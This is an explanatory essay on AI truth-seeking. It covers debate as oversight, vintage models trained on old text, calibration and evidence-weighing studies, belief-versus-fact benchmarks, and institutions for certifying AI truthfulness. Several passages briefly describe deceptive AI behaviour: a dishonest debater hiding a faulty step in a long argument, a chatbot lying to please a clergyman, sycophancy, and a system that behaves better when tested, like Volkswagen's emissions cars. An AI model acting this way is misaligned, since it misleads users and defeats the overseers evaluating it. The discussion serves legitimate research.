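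Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in the same year, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than when a single AI argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. That second finding is discouraging for the evaluators' dilemma, because a more capable AI often has the same evidence as its judges but understands it better.

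These experiments also resembled the list of payments in that the judge could rely on verified quotations. A debate about the minimum wage might instead depend on whether a particular study chose a fair comparison group, and the judge may be no better at answering that than the original question.

Long arguments cause a different problem. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater gives an argument with so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater facing a sound argument could say the same, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain conditions. Roughly, the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in how probable each step is. Some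 mathematical proofs fail that condition because one wrong step can ruin them, but a case built on many separate pieces of evidence might meet it.

Debate can only bring out what at least one debater knows. In late 1982, a debater with access to the Perth hospital's results could have told a judge about bacteria in ulcer patients, and the other debater would have had to explain their presence. Two debaters trained on the medical journals of 1980 would have had no such evidence, and the judge would probably have gone on blaming acid for ulcers.

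## Whether current models follow the evidence or the crowd

Researchers have begun to build models similar to those two debaters. A vintage model learns only from text written before a chosen date, so it can pick up the opinions of that time and the evidence for and against them, but not later discoveries.

### Models from the past

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described talkie-1930, one of the largest language models trained only on old text, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

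To check where talkie's knowledge stops, researchers measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. Descriptions of events after 1930 were less probable, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, after which the measure levelled off.

On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin, though about as well on basic language and arithmetic. Some questions concerned things nobody knew in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that differences in subject matter and poor scans explain much of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A vintage model's foolish answer about medicine may therefore come from transcription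 errors rather than from what doctors believed at the time.

Some later knowledge also leaked into talkie. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can happen because old books may have modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. The training that taught talkie to hold conversations was another source. Levine and colleagues took the first examples for it from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, but then used one modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to converse with it. They acknowledge that this made talkie's behaviour less true to the period.

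In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. To keep out later knowledge, they built its conversation training from answers that used only words in a historical source passage, plus a few function words such as "the". They then asked several vintage models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, and counted an event as recalled if the model gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question.

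| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled | Easy school science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.0% | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 0.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | – | – | 77.4% |

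(The science scores are for versions without conversation training. Guessing would score about 25%.)

The small number of leaks may partly reflect poor recall, since a model that recalls only 6% of events before its cutoff is unlikely to recall many later ones, even if its training data covers them. With more lenient marking, talkie recalled 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications that passed the date filter because their first volumes appeared before 1913.

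Modern models know far more about the past than vintage ones do. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie scored somewhat higher for authenticity of style. A modern model asked to play a doctor of 1930 would know more about 1930 than a vintage model, but it would also know how the disputes of the time turned out.

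A vintage model is also a poor guide to what people in general thought, because it reflects the texts that libraries kept and someone scanned. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text came from a single collection of digitised books from Harvard's libraries. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in a Hungarian history magazine, reports an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack that found serious methodological and historical distortions in talkie. Researchers have started to widen the range of languages, with *Lüshi-1840* (2026) for classical Chinese and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) for Polish from before 1918. *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could ask each model in such a family the same question and see at which cutoff the answer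 changes.

These tests mostly measure a vintage model's recall and writing style. To find out whether it follows the evidence or the majority, researchers would have to ask it about a question that was still disputed at its training cutoff. Most geologists still rejected continental drift at talkie's cutoff, eighteen years after Wegener proposed it. Researchers could ask talkie whether continents move, then show it the magnetic stripes that geologists surveyed in the 1960s and ask again.

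### Old physics and new observations

Michael Hla has tried something similar with physics. He trained a model, GPT-1900, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then gave it observations that the physics of the time could not explain and asked it to work out why that physics failed. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, as it should if light is simply a wave. Each electron's energy depends on the light's colour, and light too far towards the red releases none. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in packets. Other problems involved the glow of hot objects and radioactive decay.

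The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists four stages of training: general text, additional physics texts, worked examples of physics questions and answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reasoning well about the contradictions. The model scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version, v11, did better. The card gives no score from before the last stage, so we can infer little from 0.58 alone about how much the model learned from the rewards.

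There is also a good chance that GPT-1900 learned some things from after 1900. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla trained it to follow instructions using answers that modern language models had written freely. The rewards could also let in later knowledge, even if all the training text were old, because whoever designs them knows what physicists later discovered. A model rewarded for coming closer to saying that light arrives in packets will tend to reach Einstein's idea whether or not the evidence alone would have led it there. Choosing which observations to show the model helps it too, because physicists in 1900 had thousands of results to consider and no list of the three or four that would overturn their theories.

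Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, whose training text ends just before special relativity. That text covers Planck's early work on hot objects and Lorentz's theory of the electron. Comparing GPT-1905 with GPT-1900 might show the effect of five more years of evidence, except that GPT-1905's training text is also nearly twice as long.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a harder version of the test, in which a model with a 1911 cutoff would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends tests of this kind. It also recommends giving an AI system an artificial world with hidden laws and seeing whether it can invent a simple theory of them. If researchers make up the laws after the system is trained, the laws can't have leaked into its training text. But an artificial world has no experts with a mistaken consensus,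 so this test can't measure whether a system resists the crowd.

### Copernicus and seven failures

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, imagines a chatbot in 1543 that has learned mostly from church texts. A user asks it, in Latin, whether Copernicus is right. It could respond in three ways:

- It thinks Copernicus is probably right, but the user is a clergyman who might be angry, so it replies that heliocentrism is false.
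- It believes heliocentrism is false because the Pope's announcements contradict it, and says so.
- It decides that observations are a better guide than the Pope, and replies that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

The post calls the first dishonest, the second honest but not truth-seeking, and the third both honest and truth-seeking. The first two give the clergyman the same sentence, so evaluators who see only the answer could not tell a lie from an inherited mistake.

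The example is historically imprecise. The Church did not condemn the theory until 1616. The third chatbot's reasoning is that heliocentrism explains past observations better, but in 1543 it fitted them only about as well as Ptolemy's system did. A chatbot that had examined the evidence might have been more cautious. The third chatbot's conclusion that heliocentrism "might be true" was still reasonable in 1543, whereas a flat denial was not.

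Truth-seeking, on this account, is the ability to challenge one's own learned beliefs by reasoning. That leaves open when a model should challenge them, since a model that doubted everything would be useless. The post therefore approaches the idea from the other side, with seven ways to fall short of it:

1. Hiding confusion about the basic concepts behind a mass of technical detail.
2. Trying so hard to be acceptable that the answer leaves out relevant facts.
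3. Repeating common wisdom where the problem needs a new idea.
4. Confirmation bias, or reasoning towards what one already believed.
5. Latent sycophancy, in which the user's opinion affects the model's reasoning as well as its reply.
6. Holding beliefs that don't fit together.
7. Writing so vaguely that nothing could prove the answer wrong.

The project found promising measures for the first six. For the first three it used a language model as a judge, whose scores correlated at 0.595 with people's ratings on a set of difficult conceptual questions. (The post compares this with a correlation of "5.8" between two panels of NeurIPS conference reviewers, which must be a misprint because no correlation can exceed 1.) It partly validated its measure of consistency against LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes for the answers they prefer. This is an awkward way to validate a test of truth-seeking,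 because the votes measure popularity.

The measure of confirmation bias is the most interesting because it needs no answer key. It relies on a fact about probability. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a patient has a certain infection, and orders a test that detects 90% of infections but also gives a false alarm in 15% of healthy people. The chance of a positive result is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. A positive result should raise the doctor's probability to 90%, and a negative one should lower it to 15%. On average it will be

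0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%,

which is where it started. This has to be so. If the doctor expected the test to raise the probability on average, the doctor should have raised it already. In symbols, E(*p*₁ | *p*₀) = *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the probability before the evidence or reasoning and *p*₁ is the probability afterwards. Nobody should be able to predict from *p*₀ alone which way a sound reasoner will move.

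Researchers can therefore record a model's probability before and after it reasons about many questions, and fit the line

*p*₁ − *p*₀ = *a* + *b* × *p*₀.

For a sound reasoner, *a* and *b* are both zero. If *b* is positive, the model tends to raise its probabilities for claims it already rated likely and lower them for claims it rated unlikely, which is what confirmation bias looks like. Models with more of this bias also did worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers.

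A positive slope could also come from underconfident first answers. If a model initially gives 70% for claims that deserve 90%, reasoning will predictably raise those estimates and make them more accurate. A positive slope therefore indicates a problem with either the first answers or the reasoning, but we can't tell which from the slope alone.

The seven failures were largely unrelated. When the project trained models on one measure and tested them on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Only two combinations clearly helped. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion, and training for forecasting accuracy improved consistency. Instructions that made models better at forecasting did not tend to make them better at reviewing papers. If these results hold up, developers can't train for truth-seeking as a single quality, and a model that has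 stopped repeating common wisdom may be just as prone to flattery as before.

### How well models weigh evidence

The Brier score measures how good a set of probabilities is. For each claim, take the probability *p* that the system gave it and subtract 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false. Then square the result and average over all the claims:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − outcome)².

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a model gives each of ten claims a probability of 80%, and eight of them are true. Each true claim adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total and each false one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. The model would have scored 0.20 if it had claimed to be certain of all ten, and 0.25 if it had given each a probability of 50%. The Brier score is always best when the model gives the probability that matches how often such claims are true, which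 makes it a good reward for training.

In the truth-seeking project, models forecasting real events scored between 0.20 and 0.27, while a crowd of people scored 0.15 (lower is better). The largest models had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the worst-scoring model would have done better by predicting 50% every time.

Newer models have done no better on a different and probably harder task. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. They revealed up to sixteen related results from published studies, one at a time, and after each asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. The correct answer came from a held-out experiment that had tested the hypothesis directly.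 Within the margin of error, neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had a better Brier score than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

The models still appear to have learned something from the evidence. Between a hypothesis that the held-out experiment supported and one that it didn't, Opus 5 gave the supported one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. But their probabilities were consistently too low, which badly hurt their scores. The study's design may partly explain this. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were supported, whereas most combinations of drug and gene in the original data show nothing of interest, so starting from a low probability was understandable. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

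The changes in probability show more clearly whether models follow evidence. On average, every model raised its probability after a supporting result, lowered it after a contrary one, and barely changed it after an inconclusive one. But most of them changed it too much. Igoe and colleagues measured each change by its effect on the odds. If a result takes a model from 50% to 80%, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1. If such results in fact only doubled the odds that the hypothesis was right, the model should have stopped at 2:1, or 67%. The order of the results also affected the probabilities, and the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way.

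Igoe and colleagues considerably improved an open model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for good probabilities. The best version scored 0.177 and ranked 82% of pairs correctly. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, its confidence remained calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. This suggests that training can teach a model calibration that carries over to new subjects, but that the model has to learn which evidence matters separately for each subject.

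### Evidence against memory

No popular opinion contradicted those biological results. A harder test is to give the model a document that conflicts with what it learned in training.

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, asked eight open models to diagnose heart conditions from the records of intensive-care patients and to explain their reasoning. A separate classifier then checked each explanation against the patient's record. With GPT-oss-20B, 24.9% of the diagnoses were correct and had support in the record, but another 26.0% were correct even though the model's reasoning contradicted the record. Tamo and colleagues call the latter lucky guesses. Llama-3.3-70B did much better, with 43.8% supported and 9.3% lucky. A model can often get the right answer by naming a common disease, just as a doctor could without opening the file. That works until a patient has something unusual.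 (The classifier can misread an explanation, so the exact shares are less certain than they look.)

They then trained models with a reward for agreeing with the record as well as for correct diagnoses. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of correct, supported diagnoses rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Similar training on bar exam questions raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that were based on the legal passage it was given from 32.8% to 67.6%. So models neglect evidence at least partly because of what their training rewarded.

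Models can also give documents too much weight. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave GPT-4o and five other models documents with deliberately altered facts, such as wrong drug doses. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time, though less often when the altered fact was far-fetched or when they had been confident in their original answer. Both tendencies are sensible, because a single document that contradicts everything a model has learned is more likely to be a mistake than a breakthrough like Marshall and Warren's first paper on ulcers. A good reasoner would also ask what the document's claim is based on, rather than simply favoring either memory or documents.

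Retracted papers cause a related problem, because a model may have learned a claim from the original paper and the papers that cited it, but seen the retraction once or never. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, confidently repeated a claim that had since been corrected in the scientific record. We can't infer from one example how common this is.

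Models show the opposite failure with medical guidelines. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current guidelines and the versions they replaced. Models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on the old versions as on the current ones. This is mostly good for patients, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use a current model to judge whether a doctor's advice was reasonable ten years ago. The benchmark systems in the two-stage test would have to make such judgements, and a model with poor recall of the old guidelines would be too harsh on people who followed them. A vintage model with the right cutoff would work better if it were capable enough.

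Authority and social pressure can change a model's answers without offering any evidence, as happened with Qwen3's brittle beliefs. The truth-seeking project found that when a user favoured a wrong but easily defended answer without giving a reason, models became less accurate. They were also less likely to mention opposing considerations that were better but harder to think of. The user's opinion may have kept the models from finding the right answer, rather than leading them to flatter the user by lying about an answer they knew. However, the project did not look inside the models to rule out thoughts that they never wrote down.

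### Telling belief from fact

A model that weighs evidence well can still go wrong if it confuses what someone believes with what is true. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, tested 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did much better when asked about someone else's false belief, such as James's.

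This was one of thirteen tasks in KaBLE, the benchmark from the preprint *Belief in the Machine* (2024). In others, the model must judge whether a statement is true, or whether one person knows what another person knows.

The models in that study are now old. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the task with ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, and varied the phrase introducing the claim. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The larger models did well with "I am 80% confident", but their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points with "I am 100% confident".

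The cause was fact-checking that nobody had asked for. In 43% of the written reasoning that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the models checked whether X was true. When X was false, those responses were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To test this, they added an instruction to the question that either required or forbade fact-checking. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims averaged 48.3% with no instruction, 37.2% with fact-checking required and 80.7% with it forbidden.

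So these models can tell belief from fact much better than the original paper's title suggests, at least when they are kept from answering a different question. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, which may behave differently. The habit of answering a different question still matters in practice. If a patient tells a medical assistant "I believe antibiotics cure colds", a doctor needs to know both that antibiotics don't and that the patient thinks they do. An assistant that replaces the second fact with the first follows the evidence about colds but misrepresents what the patient believes.

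### When the answer key is wrong

All these tests compare a model's answers with labels, so a model will lose marks when it follows the evidence more closely than the people who wrote the labels. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examines how serious this problem is for research reports that AI systems write by searching the literature. Checking one sentence of such a report can take hours because its support may be spread over several papers.

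Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Most of these were real sentences with a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden tests right.

That figure makes experts sound worse than they are. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the reports lacked support. The specialists apparently trusted what they read too much for a test with so many errors, and they might have scored better on a typical page. Still, they had been warned about the hidden tests and their full pay depended on passing them, yet they missed many errors in subjects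 on which they had published.

Huang and colleagues therefore let AI systems challenge the labels. Their procedure, called audit-then-score, works as follows:

1. An AI fact-checker judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the official one, it has to submit evidence and a written argument.
3. An auditor, usually a human expert, compares this with the written argument behind the official label and decides which is stronger.
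4. If the challenger wins, the label changes.
5. Only then does the fact-checker get a score, based on the revised labels.

The same specialists acted as auditors over three rounds, with a stronger AI challenger each time. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. Amazon employs some of the researchers, and its account of the project, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, attributes the improvement to the change of task. An auditor compares two existing arguments, whereas an expert working from scratch has to find the evidence as well as judge it.

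The first round of audits shows when the procedure works and when it can't:

| Expert at first | AI challenger | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

When only the expert or only the AI was right, the expert ended up with the right answer about four times in five in either case. This is good evidence that the experts were weighing the arguments and not simply deferring to the AI. When both were wrong, no expert reached the right answer. If an expert and the AI make the same mistake, there may be no dispute to audit. Stronger challengers in later rounds can find some of these mistakes, but only if they have knowledge the earlier ones lacked.

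The audits required fairly little work. The first labelling took about two-thirds of the experts' time, and the number of claims that needed their attention fell from 621 to 182 by the last round. Huang and colleagues also tried AI auditors, whose decisions were more accurate than the original verdicts of the system they audited.

Huang and colleagues' own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1, reached 83.4% accuracy on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. It had helped to revise the benchmark's labels, which may have given it an advantage. On SciFact, an older benchmark it had not helped to make, its verdicts matched the labels 84.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues then examined the disagreements, attributed many of them to errors in the benchmark, and raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%. This kind of audit can only raise the score, because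 it doesn't re-examine cases where the fact-checker agrees with a faulty label.

Huang and colleagues describe the labels as an evolving consensus, though an unusual one, because a single challenger with better evidence can overturn it. But the fact-checker can only search published work, so it cannot run experiments to settle questions where that work is missing or wrong. Repeated revisions could also bias the benchmark towards the habits of the AI systems that challenge it. Huang and colleagues plan to have human experts recheck the labels whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts.

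## Who decides what an AI may call true

Huang and colleagues could let experts and AI systems argue over a benchmark's labels because little depended on the outcome. If a verdict could take a product off the market, companies would pay people to contest it, and governments would want to choose the judges. Evans and colleagues regard how to design institutions to reach such verdicts as an open research problem. They sketch a certifier, which tests an AI system before its release, and an adjudicator, which judges statements that people report afterwards.

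### Certifiers and adjudicators

A certifier would estimate how often a system states negligent falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. If one answer in a thousand contains such a falsehood, the certifier needs several thousand test questions to measure the rate, so software would have to do much of the grading. Developers could also game an average. For example, if the certifier counts falsehoods per claim, a system can improve its score by padding its answers with obvious truths.

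Good calibration would not be enough either. Suppose a system gives a 90% probability to each of ten claims, nine of them plainly true and one plainly false. It is perfectly calibrated, but the false claim could be the one its developer most wants people to believe.

Almost any system will say something false if testers try enough strange inputs. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker requirement for the worst case, which is that a system never lies to cover up an earlier mistake. Testers could ask follow-up questions that present contrary evidence and see whether the system backs down.

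The released system may also behave differently from the tested one. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that fully controlled their emissions only when they detected a test, and a developer could similarly release a system that lies more often than the tests showed. Occasional audits would help if a company lost its certificate for releasing a different system from the one it had certified. Companies could also sign their systems' statements cryptographically, so that users could check whose system they were talking to.

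An adjudicator has the advantage of seeing real conversations, but it needs records of what the system said and the context, and somebody has to report the statement. A patient who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. Evans and colleagues suggest searching the first few hundred conversations of a newly released system, where users consent. They also propose organisations, similar to consumer protection bodies, that would try to provoke falsehoods from systems already in use and publish the results. For the few disputes that matter most, an adjudicator could use a panel of specialists, or a jury of randomly chosen people with enough time to study the subject.

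Any adjudicator will make mistakes, and several safeguards are meant to limit the damage. The adjudicator would keep many verdicts provisional, reverse penalties for statements that turned out to be true, and give evidence more weight than its own past decisions. An AI could also disagree openly, for example by saying that the adjudicator would probably call its next statement false and that it was making the statement so that people could reconsider. If an institution forbids an opinion no matter how many caveats come with it, Evans and colleagues would take that as a sign that the institution is going wrong.

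A human case suggests that the most important of these safeguards is the freedom to state a doubtful claim with caveats, because it works before anybody has corrected an official mistake. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the eye doctor Li Wenliang for making untrue statements, because he had warned colleagues about several cases of what he took to be SARS. The disease was a new one, COVID-19, but he was right about the danger. The police withdrew the reprimand on 19 March, about six weeks after he had died of the disease. By then, the reversal could do little for the people his warning might have helped.

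### Capture

Safeguards like these depend on the people who run the institution. The main worry about evaluators is capture, in which people with aims other than accuracy gain control of them. In one scenario described by Evans and colleagues, a political party appoints sympathetic judges, who make biased decisions. Later judges treat those decisions as precedents, or rely on AI systems that earlier judges had approved, so the bias outlasts the party that introduced it.

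Critics of the proposal think a captured evaluator could be worse than none. If developers trained AI systems only to attract clicks, the systems would talk a lot of nonsense, and people would learn not to trust them. Systems certified by a captured evaluator would repeat the official line, and people would believe it more readily because of the certificate.

How bad this would be depends on how often the official line is wrong. Suppose it is wrong on 2 questions out of 100, and that certification raises the share of answers a user believes from 50% to 90%. For a user who asks all 100 questions, certification adds

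0.4 × 98 = 39.2 true beliefs and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 false ones.

If the official line is wrong on 2 questions in 100, an AI that follows it does more harm than good only when the average false belief does more than 49 times as much harm as the average true belief does good. If the official line is wrong on 10 questions in 100, that threshold falls to 9 times.

For most questions that is a comfortable margin. But a captured evaluator makes its mistakes where somebody powerful gains from them, rather than at random, and those are often the questions on which false beliefs are harmful. Everyone who consults a certified system would also get the same wrong answer at the same time, so fewer people would be able to notice the mistake.

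Defenders of the proposal reply that capture is a matter of degree, so we should judge an institution by its whole record. Researchers could measure what share of an evaluator's verdicts are wrong because of bias and compare it with the share at other institutions. Most questions people ask, such as whether a doctor is experienced in a certain speciality or why a program crashes, have no political side. Users who care about an issue could also ask the AI whether the issue is controversial and what the best opposing argument is, though a captured evaluator might have shaped those answers too.

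The reply assumes that bias on political questions won't spread to other subjects. But an AI that learns to satisfy an evaluator who is honest about chemistry and dishonest about politics may learn to serve the evaluator's political aims. It could then also slant answers that affect a rival's reputation, or even plant flaws in software. Or it may learn a peculiar way of reasoning that produces the approved answers, with effects on other subjects that nobody can predict. Both possibilities are speculative, but a certifier that only counted wrong verdicts could miss them.

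### One evaluator or several

Competition between evaluators is another possible protection. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that all five are captured is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that a majority are is about 0.9%. But the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Evans and colleagues recognise both effects, and lean towards having several bodies while such institutions are new, because no single group could then easily control what counts as truthful. The assumption of independence is weak, since a government that can pressure one evaluator can usually pressure the others in the same country.

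Having several evaluators helps only if people can tell which ones are captured, and people may prefer whichever one agrees with them. Critics expect each major ideology to end up with its own evaluator and its own certified AI systems, even without government involvement. There would not be a system for every combination of views, so the many people who fit no ideology exactly would have to accept some propaganda from whichever system they chose. One critic would rather restrict AI systems built to persuade people, particularly about politics. That avoids certifying anything as true, but regulators would have to decide what counts as persuasion.

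An evaluator that resisted this pressure could lose its audience. Evans and colleagues give the example of Fox News, which lost trust among Donald Trump's supporters when it called the 2020 election for Joe Biden. They suggest a strict certificate for systems that largely avoid controversial claims and a somewhat looser one for systems that discuss them with suitable caveats. This would protect the strict certificate's reputation, but users would have only the less trusted certificate to rely on for the questions where they disagree.

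Standards could also be optional. A developer would apply for a certificate, and customers who cared about truthfulness would look for it, but little would change if too few customers cared. Evans and colleagues doubt that the market will supply enough truthfulness by itself, partly because users can't detect many falsehoods and partly because much of the benefit goes to people other than the user. They compare the problem to corruption, which remains common in many countries even though customers would presumably rather deal with honest firms.

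Mandatory standards would avoid this problem within an app store, an industry or a country, but a bad rule would do more damage. It would also burden some speakers more than others. A car maker can easily verify its cars' fuel consumption, but a public health agency that wanted to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would have risked a penalty. As a compromise, Evans and colleagues borrow an idea from work on regulatory markets, in which a government sets the standard and licenses private regulators that compete to apply it.

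Decentralised bodies have no single set of judges to capture. Evans and colleagues mention Wikipedia, open-source software projects and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Software projects and prediction markets work well largely because their mistakes soon show. A programmer can test a fix for a crash by running the program, and a bet on an election pays out within months. But nobody can settle a bet on what causes the income gap between two groups. People have long accused both Wikipedia and universities of political bias on questions like that, although some academic fields seem to do well on complicated subjects without quick feedback.

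In an extreme case, the Soviet state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko in 1948 and effectively banned genetics, and Soviet biology took well over a decade to recover. Officials planned a similar conference against modern physics for 1949 but called it off, which historians often attribute to the atomic bomb project's dependence on that physics. Failed harvests were evidence against Lysenko too, but they came slowly, and people could blame them on the weather. Competition and decentralisation should therefore work best as safeguards on questions where users could soon find out the answer for themselves. They offer much less protection on questions that are political or slow to resolve, where a captured evaluator could do the most harm.

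### Rules that developers write

At present, AI developers mostly write the rules for their own systems and judge whether the systems follow them. Three of the largest developers have published at least some of their rules. None of these rules existed in March 2020, when WHO was denying that COVID-19 was airborne, but readers can still work out what each developer's rules would have required an AI to say then.

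Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies". It calls for Claude to disagree with experts when Claude has good reason to, and it treats deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. This is close to the evidence standard. In March 2020, the constitution would have required Claude to say that COVID-19 might well be airborne, that WHO denied it, and that the evidence was incomplete.

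The constitution's definition of "truthful" is less demanding, because it requires Claude to assert only what it believes, which Evans and colleagues call honesty. A model that believed WHO's denial and repeated it would have been truthful in this sense, and its mistake would have violated only the rule on calibration. The constitution is also more permissive than TruthfulQA about answers given within a tradition. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, as long as the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot.

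Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more uniform. In a pandemic, this caution would conflict with contradicting the WHO. They mostly leave such conflicts to Claude's judgement, and acknowledge that this makes its behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. An outside adjudicator would therefore find it hard to show that Claude had broken the rule.

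OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document is now organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A flat denial in March 2020 would have violated this value by hiding the uncertainty.

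An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec made objectivity a separate rule, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule, "Assume an objective point of view", was at user level, which means users can explicitly override it, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay. OpenAI makes a firmer commitment about its own conduct in *our approach to the model spec*, where it undertakes never to use system messages (instructions that the model receives before the user's) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the October revision did not change the "red line" principles, which include this commitment.

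The commitment helps guard against deliberate capture by OpenAI's own staff. It does not cover unintended bias from training, or products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. "Objective" is also ambiguous when authorities and evidence disagree. In March 2020, being objective could have meant reporting WHO's position, or reporting that scientists who study airborne particles disagreed. Worked examples could settle this, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

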